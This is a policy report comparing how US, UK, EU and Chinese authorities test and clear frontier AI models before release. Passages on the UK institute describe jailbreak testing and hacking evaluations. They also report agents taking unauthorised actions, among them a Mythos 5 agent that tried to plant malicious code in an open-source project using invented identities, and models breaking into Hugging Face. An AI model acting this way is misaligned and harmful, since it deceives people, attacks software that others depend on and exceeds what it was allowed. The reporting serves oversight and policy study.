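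Transformer reports that many people regard CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington, and the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. CAISI also appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export-control order, and its new head, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet the centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Politico listed seven officials involved in the discussions, none from CAISI. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

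### Did weak capacity cause the delays?

There is a reasonable case that weak state capacity held back both releases. Officials had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be before they acted, so a single report could set off a recall. They also had no procedure for clearing GPT-5.6, and OpenAI attributed its limited preview to the lack of a framework. Lutnick wanted to hear from every relevant part of the government, which suggests that no single office could give an answer the others would accept.

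The dispute that delayed the executive order in May probably made little difference to this. If Trump had signed on 21 May with the same 60-day deadline, the framework would have been due on 20 July, after both holds had ended. The longer failure to prepare mattered more. The Institute for Progress points out that the government had more than a year of warnings that AI models were approaching this level of hacking ability.

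A lack of expertise or access explains less. Government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and officials had been previewing GPT-5.6 for a month. Anthropic was able to compare Fable 5 with rival models by the evening of the order. CAISI could presumably have made a similar comparison before the letter went out, if anyone had asked it to and waited for the result. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders have had to rely on Anthropic's account because CAISI had stopped publishing assessments.

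Politics is the main rival explanation. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Some officials may well have welcomed a chance to punish the company.

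Concern about hacking seems to have been enough to prompt some intervention against both companies. Hostility toward Anthropic may explain why it received an immediate order while OpenAI received a request, but it can't explain the restrictions on OpenAI, which had its own contract with the Defense Department and had kept officials informed about its plans.

The answer also depends on whether capacity includes working procedures or only money and staff. These episodes are weak evidence that a shortage of money and staff caused the delays, since the government had capable people and made little use of them. The case that a lack of working procedures caused them is much stronger, because nobody had to consult CAISI, give written reasons or decide by a certain date. Transformer likewise doubts that more funding, even at the UK institute's level, would give CAISI the authority it needs.

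The June events are also some evidence against the fear that expert testers will give politicians reasons to halt models. The trigger came from a company's researchers, and the government's own testers seem to have had little influence on the order. But this is only one case, and a better-funded CAISI that looked for bypasses full time would presumably find more of them. Whether that led to more halts would depend on how well CAISI could persuade officials that most bypasses are minor.

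### The framework that nobody published

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline, an official told Semafor. It briefed invited companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those briefings or heard about them.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that officials were considering including them. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so the framework still does not create the single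 responsible office that was missing in June.

Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is likely to change. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies covered or who the trusted partners were. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they didn't know what they would be joining. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions*.

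Secrecy limits how much the framework can reduce uncertainty. The handful of companies that attended the briefings can use it to plan their launches, but their customers and investors can't plan around it, and neither can a smaller developer that expects to reach the frontier next year.

The June holds averaged 16 days. Even if the framework prevented a hold of that length on every model, its review would save time only if it added fewer than 16 days to each release. A full 30-day wait would delay releases further, unless later holds would have been much longer than the first two.

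How much the review can overlap with the developer's other work therefore matters. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form. This makes sense for testing, because early versions often lack the final safeguards, but it leaves the developer with less of its own work left to do during the review.

### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article on de facto licensing and the later piece in the law and policy publication Lawfare, argues that the administration's actions together amount to a licensing system, though no single action creates one. The order against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen to them, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. In Conner's view, the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the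 public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress.

Conner mainly worries that an administration could abuse the power to restrict models. It could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other, or hold back one company's model while a favoured rival released its own. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He would keep the power, but wants Congress to grant it temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

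Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, described the arrangement similarly from the opposite political direction. Fortune (2026) also quoted him calling it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stronger federal rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public.

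When Axios reported that GPT-5.6 could go ahead, a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need permission. That is correct under the executive order, but it is harder to reconcile with the government's vetting of the first 20 customers, or with Lutnick, who reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to have approved the model.

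The executive order gives officials no power to stop a large developer that declines a review and releases its model anyway. Officials could turn to export controls again, and a court might or might not uphold them. As long as developers consider that threat credible, they have reason to wait for approval. This applies mainly to the leading closed developers, since open models are exempt and many companies with less advanced systems appear likely to fall outside the framework too.

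### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn releases

If a settled procedure shortens delays, models released after August should have had shorter delays than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about a month after the administration finished the framework. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of hacking ability, so one might have expected a nervous government to hold it back for longer.

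The launch seems to have gone more smoothly. Altman called the government's voluntary review a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026), although he had good reason to be polite about officials who could still cause his company trouble. Astra went first to organisations in OpenAI's own restricted-access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get it "over the coming days" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026), whereas GPT-5.6 took 13 days to go from preview to general release.

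This comparison leaves out any waiting before 3 September. OpenAI had itself slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The government's review may have fitted within that delay and added no time, or it may have extended it. The review's length is unclear. A 30-day review starting at the 4 August briefing would have ended on launch day, but OpenAI could equally have submitted the model earlier or received an answer sooner.

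Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 also came out that autumn, and together they would make a better test than Astra alone. Besides their release dates, the test would require knowing when each model was otherwise ready, when the government received it, when officials finished with it, and what conditions, if any, they attached. If a wait was short, that might be partly because of the companies rather than the framework, since Anthropic had promised after June to show officials its models earlier.

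## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without power to block

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, with far more money and staff than its American counterpart. It can't require a company to hand over a model or delay a launch, so its record helps to show how state capacity affects deployment without the power to block it. Comparing British and American release dates wouldn't isolate the institute's effect, because developers often launch a model in both countries at about the same time, and a delay caused by the institute would probably hold up the American release too.

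### A research body inside government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a meeting earlier that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies whose models it tests therefore had a part in its creation.

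The AI Security Institute began as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and directed it towards threats such as weapons development, cyberattacks and serious crime, rather than bias or freedom of speech. Its research has still been fairly broad. Since the change, it has published studies of chatbots as a source of information for voters, flattery by language models and AI's effect on productivity at work.

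The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. According to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026), it has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Transformer calculates that it has almost six times the funding of the US centre, CAISI, and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer also counts CAISI's loan.

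The institute can't match industry salaries. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, formerly led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI, partly through links like hers and partly through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

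### How the institute gets access

Developers share models with the institute by agreement. In spring 2024, several leading companies had not yet let it test a model before release. Anthropic gave it pre-release access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised government testing, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported. In July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

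The institute can get much deeper access than a customer. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the models OpenAI uses to monitor safety. This material lets testers measure a model's dangerous abilities separately from the filters meant to contain them. But according to The New York Times, the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models.

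### One test, step by step

The test of GPT-5.6 began when OpenAI gave the institute early access to Sol, the most capable of the three models in that family. The institute's staff first measured how well Sol could hack. They gave it expert-level puzzles, in which a model typically has to break into software to find a hidden piece of text, and had it attack simulated company networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the results with those for the previous model:

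| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on expert-level puzzles | 95.0% ± 9.8 | 85.0% ± 11.6 |
| Completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network | 7 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Reached step 21 of 23 on a network with extra defences | 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts |

The 32-step attack would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Sol did better on every test, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the error ranges on the puzzles overlap and ten attempts is a small sample. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. It cautioned that real company networks are larger and more complex.

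OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" for hacking ability, one level below "Critical". It also had Irregular, a private security firm, test Sol, and Irregular found it equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5. The institute's result was therefore one of several available to OpenAI, which probably could have reached a decision without it.

The institute also tests whether users can get past a model's safeguards. SC Media reported that testers examined the final launch version of Anthropic's Fable 5 and, within a few hours, found a way to get answers to single hacking questions that the safeguards should have blocked. After about two days, they had extended the method to longer tasks that the model carries out on its own. The institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips from an OpenAI chatbot that was new in May 2026. The companies may have allowed more time for testing than the testers needed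 to succeed.

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that his group shares its results with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. OpenAI describes a similar cycle: it reproduces a reported jailbreak, reduces the risk and tests again. This work continues after release, so a developer doesn't have to close every gap before launch. Anthropic appears to have launched Fable 5 with a weakness the institute had found, since the testers had broken the final version.

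It's hard to tell how much the institute improved either product. OpenAI says Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those of earlier models. But the company also used other outside testers and spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for jailbreaks.

### Did any release wait?

None of the 2026 releases below is known to have waited for the institute's results.

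| Model | The institute's work | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Published its findings six days after the announcement | Anthropic had already decided on a limited preview |
| Fable 5 | Broke the safeguards of the launch version within hours | Went on sale on 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Tested Sol's hacking ability before deployment | Reached the public 13 days late, because of the US government's request |
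| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before public release and published a further study on 28 September | Launched on 3 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Had no access before release | Launched anyway |

The AI Security Institute's later study of Astra gives a rough idea of how long a power to block might delay a launch. The institute found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. It published the study 25 days after launch, so if it had been able to insist on finishing the study first, Astra might have come out up to 25 days later. The real delay would probably have been shorter, because the institute could have put the study ahead of other work, and OpenAI could have acted before the institute wrote it up for publication.

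### Two readings of the record

The UK government presents the institute's work as good for both safety and industry. When the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the government said that cooperation with companies was strengthening safeguards and would help "unlock the full potential of AI". A company that fixes a weakness before launch is less likely to face a scandal or a recall. It may also be more willing to release a model if a respected outside body has tested it for weaknesses.

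Fable 5 doesn't fit this argument well. The institute had tested it, but three days after launch the US government forced it off the market over another way around its safeguards. The British test doesn't seem to have protected Anthropic from an emergency halt, perhaps because a different government ordered it. Anthropic might have fared better if it had delayed the launch to fix the weaknesses the institute found, but that would also have slowed deployment.

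There is little evidence that the institute's work makes customers more confident either. DSIT reports that the share of British businesses using AI rose from 10% in January 2024 to 25% in January 2026, and attributes the growth mainly to generative AI. Businesses might have adopted AI just as quickly without the institute.

On the less favourable reading, the institute lends public approval to releases it can't stop. A company can release a model whatever the testers found and still tell customers that a government body tested it. Forkast, a technology news site, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 broadly even though the institute's findings suggested the model's jailbreaks might be more severe than those of Fable 5. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a statutory regulator to license frontier developers and prohibit dangerous abilities such as unauthorised self-replication. The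 New York Times reports that many people consider the institute's work insufficient, and that the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

The institute describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments and helps companies with their "safety-related decisions", which leaves the decisions to the companies. Sunak defends it by arguing that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute says publicly that it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so people who read its findings are unlikely to mistake them for approval. People who learn of a test only from a company's announcement might still think the institute approved the system, though nobody seems to have measured how many do.

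The evidence on speed is clearer. The institute has given developers warnings they could act on, and it has not visibly delayed launches. This is to be expected because the institute depends on developers' cooperation, and a company that found its tests too slow could launch without them.

### The American request of September 2026

In September 2026 the institute began to lose access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access, although comparable US organisations had received the model. Anthropic gave no explanation, and British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The UK government responded that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, according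 to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

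By then the companies had released the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. A company that wanted both governments to test a model before launch would have had to let the Americans finish first. If they used the full 30 days that the executive order allows, the British test would have either delayed the launch or come after it. Developers had no legal obligation to delay a launch for the British test.

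The administration then reversed its request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report, which The Straits Times summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days before access returned. That is the time between the two news reports, so the request itself may have lasted longer.

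Cavanaugh and Camilleri admire the institute but argue that it can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on access, such as helping to set standards for private British testing firms. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet those standards, which would help them win contracts. This would give the institute a role in AI adoption, where buyers need assurance, but less of a role in release decisions.

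### Plans for legal powers

The institute's own tests added to the pressure for a law. In late July, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). One agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to win over its maintainer. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. To see what the models could do, the institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so ordinary customers would be less likely to see this behaviour. The episode showed that a testing body needs secure facilities as well as skilled testers. In October the institute described changes to its security and the work that remained.

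On 21 July, a few days before those test runs, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Narayan had defended the voluntary system in the summer without ruling out legislation.

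ControlAI says the government had already promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. That could mean several things:

- A law that only made the institute permanent would protect it from a hostile minister, but wouldn't affect release dates.
- A power to demand models before release could add days or weeks, depending on how early developers had to submit them. It would also put companies in a difficult position if Washington again asked them to withhold models.
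- A power to refuse a release would make the institute a licensing agency. It would presumably apply only in Britain, so a developer could launch elsewhere first.

Legislators would also have to decide what counts as the product. Testing the model alone may miss what it can do as an agent with internet access, passwords and permission to run code.

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out his plans to a parliamentary committee. The institute's directors had briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

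Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

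Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he announced no power to demand a model or block its release. The Budget had added £500 million for purposes including frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The one bill he promised to pass would tighten cybersecurity rules for essential services and their suppliers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

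The compact would need American support to bind most of the companies whose models the institute tests. ABC News reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign the compact at their summit in November 2027. Unless Parliament acts sooner, the institute will probably depend on voluntary access for at least another year.

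## Rules before release in the European Union and China

Unlike Britain, the European Union and China have standing laws on general-purpose AI. China requires many public AI services to register with the government before launch. The EU imposes duties on developers but doesn't require them to wait for approval. Europeans have nevertheless received some AI products months after Americans, and China has registered hundreds of services.

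### What the AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, with duties for general-purpose models starting on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

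A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. Companies that accept the code's safety chapter report on each new high-risk model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, but they don't need its permission to launch.

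The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and Christoph describes three that increase in severity:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint outside experts to help.
3. It can require a company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For withholding information or access, it is €7.5 million or 1%. Before using the second or third power, officials may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises legally binding. A company could therefore fix a problem while its model stayed on sale. The US order against Fable 5 gave Anthropic no such chance, although EU officials are not required to offer a dialogue.

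None of this is a check before release. The Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* when OpenAI launched the model in September.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act through an amending law known as the AI omnibus. The main rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the omnibus did not change the August 2026 powers over general-purpose models.

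Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall over particular incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still collecting information in November. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed.

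### The AI Office's staff

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament, wrote that the office had about 85 staff by December, of whom only around 30 worked on implementing the Act. Its staff passed 140 about two years after the announcement. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The rest did other work, including promoting AI in robotics and health.

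Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's hiring problems to low pay, a hiring process that takes months and a requirement that staff be EU citizens. The office is also under pressure to balance nationalities. Advertised salaries in 2025 ranged from $55,000 to $120,000. The UK institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and can recruit from almost any country for many technical jobs. Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced an appointment at the end of July 2026.

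The AI Office has so few specialists that a long queue might well develop if it licensed models. It doesn't license them, so the shortage has mainly affected what it knows. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 three months later than selected partners.

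Officials also struggle to check what companies report. On the day enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one published training summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. A missing summary can lead to a fine, but it doesn't automatically keep a model off the market. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. More verification could lead to more recalls, or it could let officials resolve a concern without a recall.

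### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies have often blamed EU law for keeping AI products from Europeans. Most of the dates below come from TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* and Euronews (2025).

| Product | Delay after US launch | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI chatbot | About 18 months | Privacy law |
| Google's AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Nine months, and then only in some member states | EU regulation in general |
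| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | About five months | Competition law |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | Between two and three months | None in particular |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | About four weeks | Privacy law or the AI Act; accounts differ |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images as well as text | Held back in 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation |

The privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits how companies use personal data, including for training. The competition law, the Digital Markets Act, requires the largest technology platforms to work with rivals' products. Apple said that these requirements might force it to compromise users' privacy and security, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe*. Meta's complaint was vaguer. AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024) reported that the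 company was holding back its most powerful models because of what it called the unpredictability of EU rules.

Only OpenAI's case suggests that the AI Act played a part. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, said the Act was the law cited in that case, while Euronews (2024) suspected that the voice mode was missing because of the GDPR. None of the Act's duties applied until February 2025, so OpenAI was at most preparing for future rules. Products without a new AI model have also launched late in the EU. Meta's social network Threads arrived there 162 days after its US launch, probably because of privacy concerns.

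Many European policymakers believe companies slow their launches on purpose to undermine the rules, according to CEPA, a think tank. BEUC, a European consumer group, told Euronews that people aren't missing out if a product doesn't comply with the law. BEUC's argument may justify a delay, but the product still arrives later.

The table lists cases that attracted attention, so it can't show how common delays are. In GovAI's count of 375 releases, 11% reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a lack of computing power or poor support for European languages. Privacy law was the main regulatory barrier, and models that handle images, audio or video were affected more than text-only models.

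GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. Figueiredo (2026) reported this under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Act's duties for these models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and officials couldn't yet enforce them. GovAI's count is therefore weak evidence of how the AI Office will affect release dates now that it can issue fines.

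Meta's record suggests that companies' choices matter as well as the law. About 26% of its releases reached the EU late or never, more than twice the average for all four companies, although the same laws applied to the other three. Meta may have faced more risk because it had social media posts to train on, or it may have been more willing to withhold products while it lobbied.

The difference between the EU and the UK is more informative about state capacity. Their privacy laws are broadly similar, so GovAI attributes most of the gap to how regulators behaved. EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If the EU had matched the UK's rate, about 15 fewer of the 375 releases would have been late or missing. It isn't clear how many of those 15 were due to slow explanations and how many to tougher enforcement. More expert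 staff might have prevented the slow explanations, but more staff might also have increased enforcement.

Christoph adds that 27 national authorities enforce the GDPR, and that critics say some of them lack resources and apply it inconsistently. The AI Office can avoid part of this problem because only the Commission fines providers of general-purpose models.

Delays also became less common over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. By then, regulators had clarified how privacy law applied to chatbots, which fits the view that competent regulators speed up deployment. But companies had also hired more compliance staff and had more to gain from launching everywhere. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should still consider the risk of delay when designing and applying AI rules.

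### Late guidance and missing standards

Companies also complained that the EU passed the AI Act before it was ready to explain the law. The Commission was due to publish the code of practice by 2 May 2025 but missed the deadline. Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August* warned that companies might have little or no time between the final text and the start of their duties on 2 August. A developer planning a summer launch couldn't be sure what evidence of compliance the AI Office would accept. GovAI's figures suggest that this uncertainty held back few models, if any, perhaps because enforcement was still a year away.

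The gap was more serious for high-risk uses. Companies needed technical standards for showing compliance, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says that key ones weren't available. Member states were unprepared too. Gao reports that only eight had told the Commission about their official contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

This lack of preparation led the EU to postpone the rules by 16 months, so weak capacity made the law less strict for a time. The delay probably helped companies that wanted to sell AI for hiring or lending in 2026. It was less helpful to those that had already paid for compliance work. They also had to plan for two possible dates, since Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* shows that the Council approved the delay on 29 June, 34 days before the original deadline. The delay mostly affected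 uptake, because these rules cover particular uses of AI and don't determine when a frontier model is released.

### How China registers a service

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), oversees generative AI services under interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023. They build on earlier rules for recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and for synthetic media, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes. Services must register if they could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice takes in most public chatbots. The process has five main steps:

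1. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination of this and the generative AI filing "dual filing".
2. The company tests its training data and the model's answers, or hires someone to do so.
3. It submits the results and a description of its safeguards to the provincial CAC office.
4. Provincial officials examine the file and try out the service, and the central CAC makes its own review.
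5. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company displays its registration number.

TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, sets targets for the company's tests. The company needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and privacy breaches. Human checkers must find at least 90% of a sample of the answers acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

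An app that uses an already registered model can follow a simpler procedure at a local CAC office. Officials therefore don't have to examine the same model again for every product built on it, which saves them and the app's developer time.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that China's registration system gradually became a licensing system. In Loesel's account, registration was meant to be a light requirement that companies met after launch, but regulators began withholding approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. This supports the fear that a government will use a testing procedure to gain control over releases. But China's government already tightly controlled online speech, so a similar procedure might develop differently elsewhere.

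### The first approvals and the pace since

Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but at first opened it only to invited users. The general public got access on 31 August, when the first group of registered chatbots launched. Of those 168 days, 152 passed before the interim measures took effect and gave China a settled procedure. The first launches followed about two weeks later. Baidu also used the time to improve a product that was probably unfinished in March, and officials may have started their review before the rules began.

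Registrations then grew quickly. The figures below combine official counts reported by Cui (2025) in *China Daily*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

| Period | Newly registered services | Average per month |
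|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 64 | 16 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January to April 2026 | 120 | 30 |

China had registered 868 generative AI services by the end of April 2026, not counting more than 500 apps that had registered through a simpler local procedure. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) implies that officials added 44 services in the first three months of 2025, or about 15 a month. From August to December, they added roughly 50 a month.

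These numbers show how many applications the CAC completes, not how long each one takes. An office that reviews many files at once could register 37 services a month whether each review took six weeks or six months. The CAC lists the services that succeeded, but not when companies applied or how many applicants failed or gave up. The lists also cover all sorts of services, and only a few Chinese companies build models near the frontier. A specialised customer-service chatbot may be much easier to approve than the country's most capable model.

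Processing hundreds of applications a year takes considerable administrative capacity. The CAC has spread the work across provincial offices, made companies do much of the testing, and set numerical targets they can check before applying, all of which should shorten the wait. Without figures on staff or review times, one can't tell whether reviews kept up with applications.

### Releases outside the Chinese system

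The interim measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A company can therefore use a new model internally, sell it to some businesses or offer it abroad before registration. It can also publish the weights, which lets foreign developers use the model immediately even if the company's own Chinese chatbot has to wait for registration.

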